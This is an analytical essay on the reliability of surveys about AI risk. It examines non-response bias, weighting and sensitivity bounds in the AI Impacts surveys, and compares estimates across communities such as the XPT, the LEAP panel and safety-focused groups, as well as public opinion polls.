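AI Impacts announced its survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for about 16 minutes' work, while O'Donovan and colleagues sent two reminders and paid nothing. Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tested the payment by offering it to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone.

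A survey can offer money and a neutral invitation and still get a low response rate. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues emailed 10,550 authors from the same six venues, offered the same $50 and also said only that the survey was about AI. Of the 9,407 people the emails reached, 6.2% took part. The survey's length, a median of 30 minutes, might have put people off. So might its timing, since some of the people on the list had heard from AI Impacts only seven months earlier.

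### What the checks can rule out

Grace and colleagues have looked for bias at several points between the invitation and the final question. Their best evidence concerns people who gave up partway. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace works through a pessimistic case in which the least worried 5% left early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be what now looks like the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. (The 2022 survey was much weaker in this respect, since only 73% finished, but it produced the same medians.)

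That leaves the 492 people who opened the 2023 survey and answered nothing. They could view three pages before having to answer, and the third mentioned extinction. Grace thinks many had left by then, and people close surveys for many reasons. But on the general question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If all 492 would have answered below 5%, adding them would put the median just below 5%.

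Opinion could also influence who opens the survey. The invitation was vague about the subject, but it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could find out more. In 2022 Grace tried various combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its warnings about AI. The response rates were all between 8% and 9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment. Even in a careful one, similar response rates would not show that the logos had no effect on who replied, because a logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the rate.

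Grace's main argument still rests on the 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot gave 9%, and only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs. These figures all but rule out that a crowd of committed worriers produced the 5%, but they are weak evidence about missing sceptics. Researchers who consider the subject silly have probably not thought much about it either, so if they skipped the survey, they would be missing from the low-thought group too.

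Some people do refuse because of their views. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, who declined their 2012–13 survey, saying that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link for explaining why. Of the tens of thousands of people contacted, twelve used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". These objections suggest that some sceptics stay away, although the twelve who explained their refusal are unlikely to be typical of those who ignored the invitation.

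Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their four groups and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, two of them from a list of highly cited AI authors and one from a philosophy conference. The two AI authors expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the third respondent's estimate fell between that group's median and its later mean. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expect later dates, but they admit that three answers can't settle the question. The 25 who still didn't answer are presumably more like Dreyfus than the three who did are.

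### The differences that surveyors can see

AI Impacts knows the names of everyone it invited, so it could look up public facts about those who did not reply. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up such facts for 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents.

| Group | How often they replied | How their answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
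| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Median risk of 5%, same as academics |
| Authors with 1,000 or more citations | 69% as likely as the average invitee | 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least 5%, against 58% overall |
| People from Asia | 84% as likely as the average invitee | Earlier HLMI and a higher risk of extinction or disempowerment |

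(The FAQ gives the figure for women as 66% of the base rate. With so few people replying, the two descriptions come to nearly the same thing.)

Answers differ most by region. In 2016 respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 44 years sooner than those with first degrees from North America. For the two countries with the most respondents, the expected wait was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. In 2023 people with Asian degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. On the extinction questions they gave a median of 10%, while Europeans and North Americans gave 5%. They also gave a higher median probability than North Americans to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%), so they were not simply more pessimistic. Grace and colleagues don't explain the regional gap, and the place of someone's first degree is only a rough guide to where they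 work now.

Because of these gaps, a sample's composition affects its estimate. If a survey in 2016 had contained 20 percentage points fewer people from Asia and correspondingly more from North America, its HLMI date would have been roughly nine years later without anyone changing their mind. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their questionnaire only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China. Their respondents and those of AI Impacts therefore differ in their mix of countries as well as in the questions they answered.

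Seniority matters less, though slightly more than Grace and colleagues suggest when they say it had little effect. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Because that is fewer than half, this group's median was below the widely cited 5%, though perhaps not by much.

### Is 15% too low to trust?

In the comments on Grace's announcement of the 2023 results, "lilly", who suspected that unconcerned researchers had never opened the survey, argued that the 15% response rate was a problem, especially on such a loaded subject. Leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%. AI Impacts spent about $139,000 on payments, and the commenter thought it would have done better to offer $100 each to a random 4,000 people, which would have cost $120,000 if 30% replied. The commenter also mentioned a computer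 science professor who found the results out of line with colleagues' opinions.

Grace replied that the invitation hadn't revealed the topic, that an earlier offer of $100 had, if anything, lowered the response rate, and that impressions from conversation are hardly less biased. She is right about the last point, because people's friends are a far more selective sample than a mailing list. The commenter doubted that $100 could have put people off and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but Grace didn't say.

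The FAQ defends a 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this kind. It cites Hamilton (2003), which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys, with about 10% to be expected when more than 20,000 people are invited. This shows that AI Impacts was not unusually bad at getting replies, but not that the replies are representative, so the commenter was right to find the defence unconvincing.

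But the 60% rule is also flawed. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva (2008) pooled 59 studies that measured non-response bias and found that a survey's response rate was a poor predictor of it. The bias also varied a great deal between questions in the same survey. This is because the bias equals the share of people who didn't reply multiplied by the difference between their average answer and that of the people who did. Raising the response rate from 15% to 30% reduces the missing share only from 85% to 70%. If the extra replies come mainly from enthusiasts, the difference grows and the bias may get worse.

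Zhang and colleagues got replies from 20% of the authors they contacted for their 2019 AI survey, almost the same as the 21% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of the same two conferences. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% in the 2016 survey. Opinion may have shifted, chance may have played a part, or different kinds of people may have replied. We can't tell which from the response rates.

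It is also unclear whether any bias exaggerates the danger. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports that people who said they would probably join a survey panel mixing humans and AI had a more positive attitude to AI than people who said they probably wouldn't (3.63 against 3.13 on the study's scale). The two groups did not differ in education, so a check on education alone would have missed the difference in attitude. The study measured only what people said they would do, and they knew that AI was involved. Still, if liking AI makes researchers more willing to answer questions about it, the AI Impacts survey could be missing some of the most worried researchers as well as the most dismissive.

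### What weighting can and cannot correct

The usual remedy for an unrepresentative sample is weighting. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of respondents, each of its answers counts double. In general,

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of respondents.

The four groups invited to Müller and Bostrom's survey replied at very different rates and gave very different probabilities that the long-run impact of HLMI would be extremely bad.

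| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

The published mean risk for all respondents is 18%, though recalculating it from the rounded group means gives 17%. People from the conferences on general intelligence received only 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the replies. Weighting each group by the number invited makes each Greek answer count about three times and lowers the overall mean to 12%. This is a third below the published figure, which was higher because the most enthusiastic group was also the readiest to reply.

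Weighting works here because group membership is known for everyone and is closely related to opinion. It still relies on the 26 Greek researchers who replied having similar views to the 224 who didn't.

The same method barely changes the AI Impacts results. Among people who answered the HLMI question and gave a region, 39% had first degrees from Asia. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, their true share of the invited researchers is about 46%. Adding seven percentage points of people who expect HLMI 11 years sooner moves the date by

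0.07 × 11 ≈ 0.8 years,

so 2047 would become 2046 at the earliest. (This is approximate, because the published date comes from averaged curves.) Correcting for gender would raise women's share from about 10% to 15%. Even if the share of women giving at least a 10% risk were 20 percentage points lower than the share of men, that would change the total by only one point. Joshua Blake, another commenter under Grace's announcement, wanted AI Impacts to weight its results but expected small effects, and these sums bear that out.

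Non-response could still have biased the results substantially. Suppose worried researchers are twice as likely to reply as others of the same sex, region, sector and seniority. The sample could then match the invited population on all four characteristics, so that every weight equals one, and the survey would still greatly overstate the level of worry. To correct for opinion directly, AI Impacts would need to know what share of the invited researchers are worried, which is what the survey was meant to measure.

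### How strong would the selection have to be?

One way to avoid assumptions about people who didn't respond is to calculate the worst case. Suppose 47% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and respondents are 15% of those invited. The true share among everyone invited is then 7% (0.15 × 47%) if none of the others would agree, and 92% if all of them would. The median estimate of the risk could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the 85% who didn't respond are a majority and their answers could determine it.

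Even in a survey that doctors would trust, with a 60% response rate, the worst-case limits are wide, and the true median could lie anywhere between the respondents' 17th and 83rd percentiles. So these limits can't be used to tell a good survey from a bad one, but they show that any narrower claim about AI researchers depends on an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

A sensitivity calculation makes that assumption explicit. Let p be the share of respondents who give at least a 10% risk, and suppose such people are m times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then

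true share = p / (p + m × (1 − p)).

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended the survey in the same discussion, used a round 40% for p, which is within the range AI Impacts found. The table applies the formula to several values of m and gives the reply rates each would require.

| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, compared with others (m) | True share giving at least a 10% risk | Reply rate of the worried | Reply rate of the others |
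|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 times | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 times | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 times | 18% | 33% | 11% |

Christiano considers a threefold difference in response rates between people with different opinions implausibly large, and would be surprised even by a twofold one, given that the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The biggest demographic differences were around 1.5-fold, so Christiano would treat 40% as meaning somewhere between 30% and 50%. That is a sensible guess, but the 1.5 comes from traits such as sector and seniority, and nobody has measured how response rates differ by opinion. Much larger differences occurred in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where people from the conferences on general intelligence were more than twice as likely to reply as the most-cited authors and six times as likely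 as the Greek researchers. However, those people had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and most recipients of the AI Impacts email had no such connection.

At m = 3, nearly one AI researcher in five would still put the risk of something like extinction at 10% or more, so the view would not be confined to a fringe. The median is much easier to shift. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, and the formula reduces that share to half when m is only about 1.4. Grace calls it "highly implausible" that people strongly motivated by AI risk are responsible for the 5% median, and her evidence supports that. But if ordinary sceptics were even mildly reluctant to respond, the corrected median would fall below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%.

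Like wording, non-response distorts comparisons between years less than it distorts the estimate for any one year, as Christiano also points out, provided that the same kinds of people skip the survey each time. It also has less effect on the ranking of risks within one survey, as long as the people who skip it would rank the risks the same way.

### Measuring the bias directly

In the FAQ, Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing what difference it makes. That would replace the guess about m with an estimate. Suppose AI Impacts offered 300 randomly chosen people $500 each, 45% of them replied, and 30% of those gave at least a 10% risk, compared with 40% in the main survey. (All these figures are invented.) This would cost $67,500, about half of what AI Impacts spent in 2023. Random error on the 30% would be about four percentage points, so the ten-point gap would probably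 be real.

The result would also help estimate how many of the people who don't reply for $50 are worried. Of every 100 people invited, 15 would reply for $50, and six of those would be worried. For $500, 45 would reply, and 13.5 would be worried. The 30 extra people would therefore include 7.5 worried ones, or 25%. If the 55 who still refuse resemble those 30, about 27% of everyone invited are worried.

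Grace's experience with $100 suggests that money may not tempt well-paid researchers, so a shorter request might work better. AI Impacts could send non-respondents a single question that takes ten seconds to answer. It could also tell a random half of its list that the survey covers risks from AI and send the other half the usual vague invitation. If the two halves gave the same answers, the topic would have little effect on who responds, and whatever recipients guess from the organisers' names would have even less.

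AI Impacts may be able to check for non-response bias using data it already has. About half its respondents in 2022 replied only after reminders. If they were less worried than the people who answered at once, the people who never answered may be less worried still. Many AI researchers also signed one of the two widely publicised letters about AI safety in 2023, and AI Impacts has already matched samples of respondents and non-respondents to public records. Comparing how often signatories and non-signatories replied would give a rough value for m, though it would probably be too high, because people who sign letters tend to be more committed than people who merely put the risk at 10%.

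## How much do estimates depend on the community a respondent belongs to?

Surveyors can compare the answers of different communities that respond, but not the answers of people who don't respond. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was three times as high among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence as among the most-cited AI authors. Both groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain the gap. Later surveys have found much wider gaps between communities, although the questions usually differed too.

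### Asking people who already work on the risk

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, surveyed its attendees. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people who agreed to publication said 70% or more. The median date for AGI was 2033, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036.

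The 25% figure depends partly on what people took "disempowerment" to mean. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call an outcome disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future.

One commenter on the results objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a cluster of views common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long treated AI as a leading threat. According to the commenter, the organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, polled the guests, and presented the answers as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

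An organiser agreed that the guest list favoured such views, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter implied. The organisers highlighted some memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading any memos, though the organiser lacked full data on this.

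The complaint about the memos mostly concerns another part of the survey, in which 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for addressing the danger of people using AI to seize power. Those memos had called for more attention to that danger. The complaint about the guest list applies to the headline figures. People who think the risk of extinction is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it, so a high median at such an event is close to guaranteed. Another commenter pointed out that the guest list also affects timelines, because someone who expects AGI in a century has little reason to work on AI safety now.

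The guests did not even represent everyone who worries about AI. A third commenter listed five other groups with their own views, including campaigners for pausing AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of them were decently represented.

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) describes an earlier survey of a similar community. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The recipients included the institute's own researchers, people who had recently left OpenAI, and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

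Bensinger asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. A second question asked about the same outcome if the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median was 30%. Neither question was limited to extinction or disempowerment, so these figures aren't directly comparable to the summit's 25%. As one respondent noted, a future far better than the present could still be drastically worse than it might have been.

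Bensinger warned that people's opinions might have affected whether they replied, and that knowing the surveyor's high estimate might have influenced their answers. Colleagues from Bensinger's institute made up 15% of the people asked and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so they were not greatly overrepresented. But 17 of the 44 respondents named no employer.

The survey also showed that a member of a community can overestimate how much its members agree. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim similar to the one about too little safety research. Only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so. Bensinger first made the prediction in 2017 and attributes part of the difference to changes in the field since then. The XPT participants most convinced of the danger from AI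 also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it.

### Experts and superforecasters in the XPT

In the XPT, two communities, superforecasters and experts, answered the same questions at the same time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then joined groups of their own kind, and later debated in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about an eighth as high.

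The experts' figure comes from only 29 people. Of the 80 experts in the tournament, 32 specialised in AI, 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks. About 42% of all the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The institute said the people who signed up could not represent experts in their fields generally.

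A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that personality may also have affected who took part. Spending months making forecasts is natural for a superforecaster but unusual for an academic with other work to do, so the experts who agreed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. The reader proposed giving everyone a personality test and recruiting a third group of professors and doctoral students from unrelated subjects.

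The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about risks other than AI. Another reader calculated that the nuclear experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was almost the same. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the tournament's more general questions, reports that the experts' median year for human extinction was 6261 and the superforecasters' was 15,000. So the gap can't come only from the arguments about AI that circulate among safety researchers. It could still come from belonging to a community that worries about several threats, since effective altruists also study nuclear war and pandemics.

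Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain a little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' 6%. In the tournament itself, the same superforecasters had given 0.225% and the experts who answered had given 2%. Assuming AGI therefore reduced the ratio between the groups only from nine to six. Extending the deadline to 2200 as well gave medians of 3% and 7%, a ratio of just over two, so a large part of the disagreement may be about how soon disaster would follow. (The follow-up question did not say that AI had to be the cause.)

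The groups also disagreed less about what to do than about the risk. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on nearer events, so their records don't settle which group to believe.

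### A broader panel of experts

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Its experts come from a wider range of professions than the XPT's AI experts did. The policy group draws on some organisations with ties to effective altruism, such as GovAI, but also on the Brookings Institution and AI Now, which is better known for criticising the industry over present-day harms.

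In Wave 8, which ran in April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI in an unusual way. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happens. AGI here means a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
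- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote in the same report describes the standard as "top human performance", which is higher than the 90th percentile.)

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' 2047. These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the 20% chance that it won't happen this century. The experts' overall chance by 2050 is roughly

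0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

Their chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, judging by the other dates they gave. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The summit's respondents expected AGI about 25 years sooner than LEAP's did, even though the summit's definition included physical jobs and LEAP's does not. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and requires a majority of the panel to agree. Nobody has asked both groups about both definitions, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from differences between the groups.

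In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about catastrophes. Like the XPT, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe under slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' medians, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute, with the XPT's.

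| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

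### Recruitment, question or date?

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. LEAP's first report, which covered waves from 2025, found no statistically significant difference between them on 69% of forecasts about AI progress. They differed significantly on the other 31%, whereas chance alone should produce significant differences on only about 5%. Where the groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Such gaps are much smaller than the eightfold gap over extinction.

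The type of question explains much of the contrast. LEAP's first three waves asked about topics such as electricity use, scientific research and jobs, and none of the reported results concerned extinction. In the XPT, the participants most and least worried about AI also gave unexpectedly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. People can expect the same next ten years and still disagree about whether humanity will survive the century. In Wave 9, superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts for the smaller disaster, so they do not simply give low estimates for every bad event.

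Recruitment probably affects estimates too. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so their overall estimate should be somewhere in between. The XPT's experts put it at 12% without assuming rapid progress. AI advanced enormously between 2022 and 2026, which should have made people expect the danger sooner, yet LEAP's newer and broader panel was less worried. This suggests that the choice of panelists affected the estimates. However, describing both a slow and a rapid scenario may have encouraged LEAP's experts to spread their two answers apart.

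Views on AI progress seem to depend on when the survey was run. In 2025 and again in 2026, LEAP asked people to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and agriculture is a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. If superforecasters' views on extinction have moved in the same way, the XPT's 0.38% estimate is out of date. The simplest check would be to ask LEAP's panel the XPT's extinction question in its original words.

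### Do worried people join, or do members become worried?

Estimates could differ between communities because people who are already worried choose to work on AI risk, because people adopt their colleagues' views, or because those who work on the subject learn things that would worry anyone. How much weight the AI risk community's estimates deserve depends on the explanation. If members know something others don't, outsiders should move towards their estimates. If members mostly copy one another, fifty of their opinions may be worth only a few independent ones. If they were worried before they started the work, a high median at a safety conference reflects who attends and is little evidence about the danger.

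Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, leans towards knowledge. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. Respondents rated their familiarity with ideas from AI safety, such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to seek some of the same things, including their own survival. For 63% of them, the term was new or no more than a name. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

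People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). A few safety researchers could have produced most of it. They made up 9.3% of the sample, which means ten people at most, and they naturally know the terms of their own field. The correlation that a difference between two groups creates on its own is

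p(1 − p) × d₁ × d₂,

where p is the smaller group's share of the sample and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the groups on the two answers, in standard deviations. The safety researchers were about 1.5 standard deviations less likely to call the risks overstated. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the concept (an assumption for illustration), the result is

0.093 × 0.907 × (−1.5) × 1.5 ≈ −0.19.

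Knowledge might therefore be almost unrelated to worry among respondents who are not safety researchers. Recalculating the correlation for only those respondents would test this.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether information changes minds. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about advanced AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect. The test was weak because only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per passage, and each read for less than five minutes. If Field had compared only the final answers, the averages for two passages would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale to stand out from chance.

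Much longer exposure to the arguments has not produced agreement either. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried and sceptical participants in the XPT's follow-up largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet their estimates barely converged. Ignorance of the arguments can't explain that kind of scepticism, though it may still explain the views of the many AI researchers who have never come across them.

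### What researchers say about their own communities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will automate AI research and so speed up its own development. The group included seven people who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to this, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

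Interviewees offered evidence for all three explanations. Some at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which would mean they held their beliefs before they joined. Others described pressure from colleagues and employers. A doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while company researchers said their leaders encourage them to discuss it. More sceptical interviewees noted that companies depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what they can do. But a former company researcher attributed the belief to knowledge, saying that people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false.

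These remarks suggest explanations to test but can't establish which matters most. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations or personal contacts. The four former company researchers held mixed views, which might mean that belief fades when people leave or that doubters are more likely to leave.

LEAP found no such divide between professions. It compared its groups of experts in pairs on each question about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. But only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at the five leading companies it named, so the average could easily mask views specific to those companies.

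### Data that would separate the explanations

To learn whether joining a community changes people's estimates, surveyors would have to question them before they join, which almost none of these surveys did. AI safety fellowships are a good place to try this because they can't take everyone who applies. A surveyor could question all the applicants before the decision and again a year later, then compare those who just got in with those who just missed, since the two groups should have been about equally worried to begin with. In a separate experiment, surveyors could teach the arguments for and against AI risk to randomly chosen researchers who have no contact with the community.

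| If this is the main cause | Future members before they join | Applicants who just got in, compared with those who just missed | Researchers taught the arguments on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern leads people to join | Already more worried than their peers | About as worried a year later | Little change |
| Membership shapes belief | About as worried as their peers | More worried a year later | Little change |
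| Knowledge changes belief | About as worried as their peers | More worried a year later, if they learned more | More worried |

Several causes could operate at once, and the same data would show how much each contributes. Suppose, using invented figures, that future safety researchers put the risk at 20% before joining and 25% two years later, while their peers stay at 8% throughout. The final gap would be 17 percentage points, of which 12 existed before anyone joined, so about 70% of the gap would come from who joined. LEAP could already collect a little of this evidence, because it will survey some people both before and after they change jobs.

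### Sceptics choose their communities too

Ordinary AI researchers may be a self-selected group, just as safety researchers may be. Someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity has a good reason not to help make it more powerful, so research on AI capabilities may attract people who think the danger is small. Suppose half of all suitable students would put the risk at 10% or more, but those students are only two-thirds as likely as the others to go into AI research. Then only 40% of researchers would put the risk that high, even if all of them answered the survey honestly.

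The size of this effect is unknown, and worry doesn't keep everyone from working on AI. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although many worked on such automation or for companies pursuing it. Some people may join a leading AI company because they think the technology is dangerous and want to influence it.

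Superforecasters are also a community. Hadshar points out that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their low estimates of AI risk may not be independent either. Their records are mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, where expecting little to change is often a sensible starting point. A reader of the XPT announcement observed that some other forecasters with strong records, including a team called Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that these cases were few and that community ties could explain them too, but the cases suggest that forecasting skill alone doesn't lead people to a figure as low as 0.38%.

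## What do polls of the general public measure?

Polls of the general public sound more alarming than almost anything AI researchers say. After one poll in October 2025, Android Central published an article titled *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. But the share of Americans who seem to fear catastrophe from AI ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters, depending on the poll.

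The October 2025 figure, 53%, comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives 27%. A Politico poll described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) found 63%, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 73%. The table also includes a question about technology in general from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

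| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults, online | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults, online | How large the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
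| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, telephone | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov | 2026 | Adults, online | Concern that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 41% very or somewhat concerned |

### Likely, worrying or risky

Someone who puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 5%, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, would probably tell Yahoo/YouGov that this is "not very likely". The same person could tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, because a 5% chance of everybody dying is worrying, and tell Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate or significant. They would then count towards the 63% and the 73% but not the 53%.

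Answers to questions about concern depend on how likely respondents think an outcome is, how bad they think it would be, and how much they tend to worry. Questions about the size of a risk are ambiguous because people call a risk large either when it is probable or when the stakes are high. Among Politico's answer options, "almost certain" (17%) describes a probability, but "significant" (20%) and "moderate" (26%) could also describe the stakes.

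Questions that ask "how likely" come closest to asking for a probability, but people still answer them in words. "Somewhat likely" might mean 20% to one person and 60% to another. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% is the share of people who chose either of two answers out of four, not a probability, and nearly two-thirds of that group chose "somewhat likely." When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%. Yahoo/YouGov set no deadline, which may explain some of the difference but probably not most of it.

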